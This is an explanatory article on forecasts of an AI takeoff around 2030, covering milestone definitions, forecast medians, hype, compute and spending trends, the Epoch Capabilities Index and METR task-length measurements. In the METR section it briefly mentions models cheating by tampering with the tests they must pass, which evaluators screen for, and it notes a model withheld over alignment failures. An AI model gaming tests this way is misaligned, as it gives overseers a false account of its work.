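# Forecasts of a rapid AI takeoff around 2030 and the hype cycle around new generative AI releases

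## What the forecasts predict and what hype means

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request. Some forecasters expect it to take over AI research within a few years. They argue that progress would then speed up sharply because each generation of AI would help build the next. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the charts behind such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

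Much of the wider disagreement about AI and 2030 comes from imprecise language. People attach the same date to different events, or quote a forecast's most likely year as if it were certain. The people who worry most about AI also don't all share the shortest forecasts. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the consensus even in that small community is that the extreme dangers are a few years away rather than a few months.

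### Models, products and releases

Developers make a generative model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or part of one). The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the word that actually followed becomes more probable. In symbols, it lowers the loss

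$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that prediction adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Trillions of such corrections leave a model with broad knowledge and no particular habit of being useful.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. For a chat reply, the grader is often another model that imitates human judgements. For code or mathematics, it can be a program that runs the tests or checks the answer, which makes it easy to give the model a lot of practice in those subjects.

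Different companies can carry out the two stages, so a model with a new name may not be newly pretrained. In March 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #161 Part 1*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, looked like the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 with added reinforcement learning.

A product combines a model with the software that puts it to work. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as harnesses, which break a large project into tasks small enough for a model to handle. Better software can therefore improve a product even when the model stays the same.

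A release is a company's decision to let outsiders use a model or product. Zvi's *AI #188*, from the autumn of 2026, includes examples of building, announcing and releasing a model as separate events. OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of alignment failures, meaning it did not reliably behave as its makers intended, but the company did launch Dots, an always-on agent that runs on Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with strong benchmark scores before Zvi had access to check them. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November.

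Release dates are a rough guide to what a company has built, because companies use models internally before releasing them. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated this gap at 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months.

### What counts as arrival

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Its arrival date therefore depends on how quickly firms and governments use AI as well as on what the technology can do. The researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast this milestone in 2020, starting from the computing power needed to train a human brain. Her median was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

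Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it loosely means AI that can do almost everything. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grades instead of a single threshold. According to Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, these range from "Emerging", slightly better than an unskilled worker, through "Expert", at the 90th percentile, to "Superhuman". Zvi reported that the first person to use the term said in March 2026 that AGI was already here. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term, except as a vague label, and forecasts narrower milestones.

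The earliest of these is the Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People may still decide which experiments are worth coding. Older forecasts use a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic required that a company be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

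A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI system that a company would rather use alone than have a team of the best human AI researchers working without AI. Besides coding skill, it needs research taste, which is the ability to choose a direction, pick experiments and draw the right lesson from the results. The AI Futures Project's earlier definition required AI that could match a company's best researchers if there were 30 times as many of them, each working 30 times as fast. The project dropped both multipliers in December 2025, so forecasts of this milestone made in 2026 have an easier target than those made in early 2025.

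Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Project's thought experiment, such an AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though perhaps not all of them at once. Employers might take years to use this ability, so AI could well reach this milestone before it is transformative.

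Two people who both accept Eli Lifland's forecasts from the turn of 2026 could give dates about three years apart without disagreeing, because they were asked about different milestones. One, asked when AI will replace the programmers at an AI company, might answer 2032, which was Lifland's median for an Automated Coder. The other, asked about AGI, might take the term to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI and answer January 2035, the median Lifland gave in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

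Wesney overstates the case in attributing the spread in public AGI dates almost entirely to mix-ups of this kind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides a counterexample in the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree about how well benchmark scores reflect progress towards human-level AI, and a sharper definition would not settle that.

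Forecasts can also change with the wording of the question, even when the milestone is nearly the same. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by the difference between the milestones.

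### Timeline and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and it is rapid if it takes months or a few years. The usual end point is artificial superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

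A forecaster can expect AI milestones to arrive late and still expect a rapid takeoff. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder was still more than six years away, but he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within one year of it and a 60% chance within three. Someone could also expect automated coding in 2027 and then a long wait for superintelligence, if they think further progress needs more chips or experience of jobs outside software.

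People who hold one of the two beliefs tend to hold the other. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some of the assumptions that make automation arrive early also make it more powerful afterwards. Self-improvement was at least as aggressive as the group had assumed for its earlier and faster scenario in 17% of all simulated futures, and in 35% of those in which superhuman coders arrived in 2027.

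### The most likely year and the median year

That earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known example of a forecast whose date was misunderstood. It tells a detailed story in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows. The year 2027 was the forecasters' mode, the single year they considered most likely, but many readers took it as their prediction of when this would happen. The forecasters' medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of happening, were later.

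The most likely year and the median year differ because such forecasts are lopsided, since AI can arrive very late but not in the past. For example, an invented forecast might give a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. The forecast also gives a 77% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

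In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, and that of three professional forecasters the pair consulted was 2033. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had a median of 2027 when the writing began and 2028 by publication. The team kept the original year because it was still his modal prediction and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that basically everyone on the team had seen 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

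When the AI Futures Project published forecasts with later dates at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its predicted date for the end of the world. The group objected that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared its old mode with its new medians, which made the shift look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, which is still a substantial change in nine months. The group was partly responsible for the confusion because, by its own account, it had not reported the old medians or the new mode very prominently.

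### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many of these dates also assume that nothing major will slow AI development, a condition people leave out when they repeat them. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies. Later the group was less careful. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not been clear about whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen at full speed, and that its members had made different assumptions. It said its forecasts would from then on describe a world that moves as fast as is technically feasible. The November 2026 forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

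The condition can change the headline. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance in 2027 if nobody slows down, a 10% chance if somebody does, and puts the odds of a slowdown at one in four. The unconditional chance is then

$$0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.475.$$

"Probably in 2027" has become "probably not", with no change of mind about the technology. (A slowdown would also make the conditional forecast impossible to score, because its condition would have failed.)

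This makes some disagreements hard to interpret. In response to the November update, Zvi put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and presented this as disagreement with the AI Futures Project. He attached no condition to that figure, but in the same passage he said that if nobody does anything to slow down, he would be surprised not to see something close to the milestone by the end of 2028. It is unclear how much of the difference over 2027 concerns AI and how much concerns politics.

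### Hype

Hype is expectation that exceeds the evidence available at the time, so the eventual outcome does not settle whether a claim was hype. Someone who promises automated researchers by next December because of one impressive demonstration is hyping them, even if they arrive on time. Likewise, a forecast that gave them a 30% chance on good grounds does not become hype if they fail to arrive by then. Gartner's hype cycle is a curve on which expectations of a technology peak, collapse and partly recover. It tracks only the expectations, not whether the evidence justified them.

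The available evidence differs from person to person. The biggest influence on the November forecasts was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, about the pace of progress inside Anthropic. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. METR's staff might therefore have data that fully support an expectation, while a reader who adopts it from the published version is taking much of it on trust.

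Gary Marcus accused Kokotajlo and colleagues of hype in a November 2025 post, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He called their scenario a work of fiction with thin logic, and said that such material practically served as marketing for AI companies. Thin logic is the right kind of criticism to make, because anyone can check it against the forecasters' data and models. His argument from the postponement was weaker, because it treated the most likely year as a scheduled date. He also stated flatly that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, but a delayed forecast does not justify that certainty.

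Judgments that a release is overhyped can look poor in retrospect. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), a column for a Japanese technology site, Isshiki (一色) recalled thinking that the fuss over ChatGPT's launch was excessive, but soon realising that the launch had been a major turning point. Isshiki's explanation was that people who know a technology well tend to see each advance as a continuation of what came before. This doesn't show that the enthusiasts of 2022 had good grounds, since some of them may have been right by luck.

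AI can likewise be improving quickly over the long run even when a new product is modest, because a product shows only what AI can do at one moment. The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues includes both. In its opening chapter, "Stumbling Agents", set in mid-2025, companies advertise AI personal assistants that can order a burrito, but the assistants bungle tasks in ways that amuse people online, and few people use them. Meanwhile, out of public view, more specialised agents begin to change how programmers and researchers work. These forecasters therefore expected a disappointing assistant in 2025, as a sceptic would have.

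## Extrapolating computing power, efficiency and spending to 2030

The oldest argument for an AI takeoff around 2030 is based on the inputs to AI development. Models have become more capable as developers trained them with more computation and better algorithms. The amount of computation and the efficiency of the algorithms have both grown quickly for years, so forecasters can project them forward and ask what the resulting models might do.

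### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two inputs in one number. It is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms:

$$E(t) = C(t) \times A(t)$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which researchers count in FLOP, and $A$ is the improvement in algorithms since some starting date. If a new method matches an old model with a third of the computation, $A$ is 3. When computation grows by a factor $g_C$ each year and efficiency by $g_A$,

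$$\frac{E(t)}{E(0)} = (g_C \times g_A)^t.$$

The usual source for growth in computation is the research institute Epoch AI. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The interval is narrow, but it describes an average over several years in which companies disclosed more than they do now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cautions that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The 5x figure therefore describes the early 2020s well but is less reliable for 2026.

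Efficiency gains are much harder to estimate. The common figure of about 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computation needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. Its 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 1.8x to 5.3x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead and reaches results consistent with earlier work. Estimates can be far above 3x if they also count gains from better training data or from training small models on the output of large ones.

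Gains in the efficiency of running a model can be mistaken for gains in the efficiency of training it. Meta's Llama 3-8B, from April 2024, scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index than Llama 2-70B, from July 2023. It has about a ninth of the parameters, so it takes much less computing power to run. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion. The computing power needed for training depends on parameters times tokens, and that product is only about 15% lower for the newer model.

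The AI Futures Project, which uses effective compute in its forecasts, acknowledges that nobody can measure efficiency without first choosing a measure of capability, because efficiency means reaching equal capability with less computation. The group also considers it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines what a model can do.

Suppose computation grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, or about 50,000x over four years. If computation grows only 2.5x a year, the four-year total is about 3,200x. If computation still grows 5x a year but efficiency grows 10x, the total is more than 6,000,000x.

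AI performance tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, not in proportion to it. The 50,000x case amounts to 4.7 tenfold increases and the 3,200x case to 3.5. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points to a capability index. On that assumption, halving the growth of computation slows progress by only about a quarter, so four years of progress would take about five and a half.

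Even that probably overstates progress in the slow case, because finding better algorithms also takes chips. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If companies have fewer new chips for experiments, efficiency may also grow more slowly.

People who agree about the amount of computation can also disagree about its effects. In a podcast apparently recorded in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman, two researchers at Epoch AI, both expected a training run of $10^{29}$ FLOP by 2030, which they described as a thousand times larger than the runs of the time. One would not have been surprised if people had stopped writing code by then, while the other would have been very surprised.

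### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To connect inputs with abilities, forecasters need a measure that works across many generations of models. A single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale, using a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

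Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula. A model $m$ with capability $C_m$ takes a benchmark $b$ with difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, and its expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. Increasing ECI from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

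The fitting software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It uses no release dates or computation figures, so the method does not assume that capabilities rise over time. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those numbers are arbitrary, and only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI cautions that developers can inflate their models' scores by optimising for particular benchmarks, and that equal differences on the index need not correspond to equal differences in anything else people care about.

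These are some of the models that set a new record on release, with scores from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
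| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The jump in late 2024 coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a trend with a single bend and placed the bend in April 2024, with scores rising about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, though it cautions that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. It also fitted separate trends for the two kinds of model, which rose 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models, starting in September 2024 for the latter. Progress roughly doubled in speed under both methods, but the exact month of the bend deserves little weight.

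It is less clear how general the speed-up was. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on the ECI, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete), but not on a measure based on WeirdML. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. However, its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three independent measures would be.

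The faster line has held up since. Epoch AI fitted it to models up to June 2026, and it predicted a record ECI of about 165 for early September, with a 90% interval of roughly 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The line reaches 170 at the start of 2027. Continuing at the same slope to the start of 2030 would add 42 points, almost as many as separate 170 from GPT-4's score. Today's benchmarks could not confirm such a gain, however. On ARC-AGI, for example, the formula already gives a score of 99% at an ECI of 170.

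A single strong model can also look like a new trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Outside estimates put the same model on trend on Epoch's own index. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and might be about five times as large. A company can't repeat such an increase every two months.

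### What could slow the growth before 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training computation, then growing about 4x a year, could keep growing until 2030. It examined electric power, chip production, data and latency, meaning the delays in a training run that extra chips cannot remove. It concluded that a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest constraints. *What will AI look like in 2030?* (Owen, 2025) also considered investment costs and again found the obstacles surmountable.

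A company may not choose to do a training run just because it is feasible. Sevilla and Edelman expected annual growth in training compute to fall from 5x to between 2.5x and 3x. The largest run in Epoch AI's list of key findings is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A run of $10^{29}$ FLOP would be 200 times larger. Starting from Grok 4, runs would reach that size in late 2028 with growth of 5x a year, in spring 2030 with 3x, and in spring 2031 with 2.5x.

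**Power and buildings.** The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of the maximum. If the whole site worked on one model for nine months, it would deliver about

$$1.5\times10^{6} \times 4\times10^{14} \times 2.3\times10^{7} \approx 1.4\times10^{28}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

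That is a seventh of $10^{29}$. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a large enough site would exist by mid-2028. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies would have to be starting on it now. Meta's Hyperion site, expected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, would not be enough by itself to keep up that pace. Developers could instead spread a training run over several sites.

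Part of the past growth in computing power came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020 and should reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

Training runs have a limited useful length because a company that starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Suppose a model must be finished by a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $r$. A run of length $L$ yields effective compute proportional to $L e^{-rL}$, which is highest when $L = 1/r$. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x, the best length is $1/\ln(4.47)$ years, or eight months. A company planning a longer run would do better to start later. Without the extra 1.4x from longer runs, growth of 5x would drop to about 3.6x unless developers added chips faster.

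**Data.** Under the standard scaling rules, developers get the most from a training budget by increasing both parameters and training text in proportion to the square root of computation. A run with 200 times the computation would need about 14 times as much text. Developers can add images, video and text written by other models, but nobody has shown how much of the additional text these can replace. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes his forecast slightly later for this reason.

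Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Leading developers' compute can grow faster than chip production for a while if they take a larger share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow no faster than that of the industry as a whole.

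### Capital spending

The industry's growth depends on how much companies can spend. The largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by about 70% in 2025 and planned similar growth for 2026. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of \$1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product.

AI developers' spending on compute, most of which goes to rented capacity, has grown even faster. OpenAI committed about \$50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with \$433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

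The cloud companies can no longer easily pay for this out of current income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings.

Once leading developers have used up the spare chips, keeping their compute growth at 4x a year would require spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Doubling from \$1 trillion in 2027 would mean \$8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of present world output. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI has by then begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Yet in November 2026 the institute still wrote on its trends page that growth in training compute and costs appeared set to continue through 2030. The spending analysis seems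 the better guide because it works out what that growth would cost once the spare chips are gone. It does not imply that growth would stop suddenly, since even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, and the chips would keep improving.

### Why 2030 keeps coming up

A slowdown in inputs around 2030 makes a breakthrough more likely in each year before it than in each year after. If a given milestone requires an unknown amount of effective compute, equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten tenfold increases, then growth of 15x a year covers about 1.2 of those increases annually. Each year from 2027 to 2030 therefore has a 12% chance of containing the milestone, for a total of 47% by the end of 2030. If growth then drops to 3x a year, the annual chance falls below 5%, less than half the earlier rate, and the median arrival date is in 2031.

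Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated this view early, in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that computation and algorithms each contributed about half an order of magnitude of progress a year, and added the gains from turning chatbots into agents. He thought it quite plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He also expected progress to slow in the 2030s, when companies could no longer multiply their spending. Todd reached similar dates from the output side in 2026, expecting something like AGI in three to four years if existing trends continued.

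The argument explains the shape of these forecasts better than it justifies their confidence. If the milestone could lie anywhere in the next twenty tenfold increases, the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 is only 24%, and we can't determine from the compute data whether ten or twenty is the right range. Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research have a separate reason for short timelines, since faster gains in efficiency could make up for slower growth in chips.

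### Objections to the extrapolation

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow from about 2027, partly because companies cannot keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so easily. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can raise that spending fiftyfold without much affecting the total. Once the share reaches half, further increases require the total to grow too. On this reasoning, some of the fast progress since 2024 would be a one-time gain that forecasters have mistaken for a trend.

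Ord also stresses the cost of inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. Better training improves a model's results every time it is used, but a model that gets better results by thinking ten times as long costs about ten times as much to run on every task. AI could therefore achieve high scores well before it is cheap enough to do the same work on a large scale.

Epoch AI's figures support Ord's view that input growth will slow, since Epoch AI expects leading developers' compute to grow more slowly within a few years. The evidence on inference is mixed. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x, according to Epoch AI, so each unit supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. But Epoch AI's researchers also found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply. The ECI's growth had not slowed by September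 2026, but that is not evidence against a forecast about 2027.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, however much computation they use. He argues that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, and that an intelligent system needs an internal model to predict the results of its actions. He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, only 37% of thousand-step answers will avoid one.

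The calculation is correct, but the assumption behind it has become less realistic. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and a coding agent can run a test and fix what failed. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer, but it applies more to robotics and laboratory work than to programming. Even if he is right about human-level intelligence in general, an Automated Coder could still arrive before 2030.

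Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks fail on problems unlike their training data, and that reliable reasoning also needs explicit symbols and rules. In 2022 he said that deep learning was hitting a wall. The best model's ECI has risen by about 40 points since GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Marcus can partly answer this by pointing to the many recent systems that combine a neural network with programs that run code and check results, which he counts as support for his view. The lack of a speed-up on WeirdML also weakly supports his concern about unfamiliar problems. Scores on benchmarks that developers did not train for, in fields where software cannot check the answer, would test his objection better than a further small rise in the ECI.

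## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI completes

METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person, which is easier to relate to a particular job than a score of 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. This horizon has doubled repeatedly since 2019, and forecasters can extrapolate the trend to estimate when it will reach a month or a year of human work.

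### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing how long people take to complete tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of more than a hundred tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR hires professionals who average about five years of experience and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

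METR then connects the model to a harness and runs it six times on every task, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by tampering with the test it was supposed to pass. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(\ln t - \ln h)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

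Here $p(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A hypothetical model succeeds in 90% of runs on 15-minute tasks, 75% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 9 to 1, 3 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 3, so they fall to a third each time the task length quadruples. A curve with $h$ = 4 hours and $k$ = 0.79 passes through all four points, though real results scatter around the curve. The model's 50% horizon is four hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so $(t/h)^k = 1/4$, and solving for $t$ gives an 80% horizon of 42 minutes.

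A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, measured by how long it takes people. People often misread it as the time an AI agent can work by itself, but agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary between tasks of the same length, so an agent with a four-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

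### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

Most of the values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
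| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The time horizon grew 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, or 7.5 doublings in 35 months, one every 4.7 months. METR estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled every seven months for models since 2019. In January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an expanded task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and found a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models since 2023 (METR, 2026).

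Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, tried to allow for the faster pace in her January forecast. She guessed that the longest time horizon of any model at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with only a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

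On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, that is less than six weeks of growth, so it matters little for a forecast about 2030.

Running out of hard tasks was a bigger problem. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

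METR responded on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new suite, which adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months, close to the 3.5 months that *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January revision, had taken as the recent pace, so the longer tasks gave no sign of a slowdown.

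### From 16 hours to a working year

If a horizon doubles every $T$ months, it grows from $H_0$ to $H$ in

$$T \times \log_2(H/H_0)\ \text{months}.$$

Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the faster and slower doubling times give these dates:

| Target at 50% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months: March 2027 | 24 months: March 2028 |
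| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months: April 2028 | 49 months: April 2030 |

Even if the horizon doubles every seven months, as in the old trend, it reaches year-long tasks in 2030. The starting value is a lower bound, because METR could only establish from its tasks that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more. If it was 32 hours, each date would be one doubling earlier, which is 3.6 months on the faster trend and 7 months on the old one.

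The faster column also combines a starting value from the old suite with a growth rate from the new one. The same model may have a different horizon on each suite, so a date in that column could easily be off by several months even if the trend continues exactly.

### What the horizon leaves out

A 50% success rate is a low bar, as Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when the Mythos result caused alarm. Horizons are much shorter at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is nearly 11 times the second, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If that gap persists, AI would reach 80% success on year-long tasks in spring 2029 at the faster rate and spring 2032 at the slower one.

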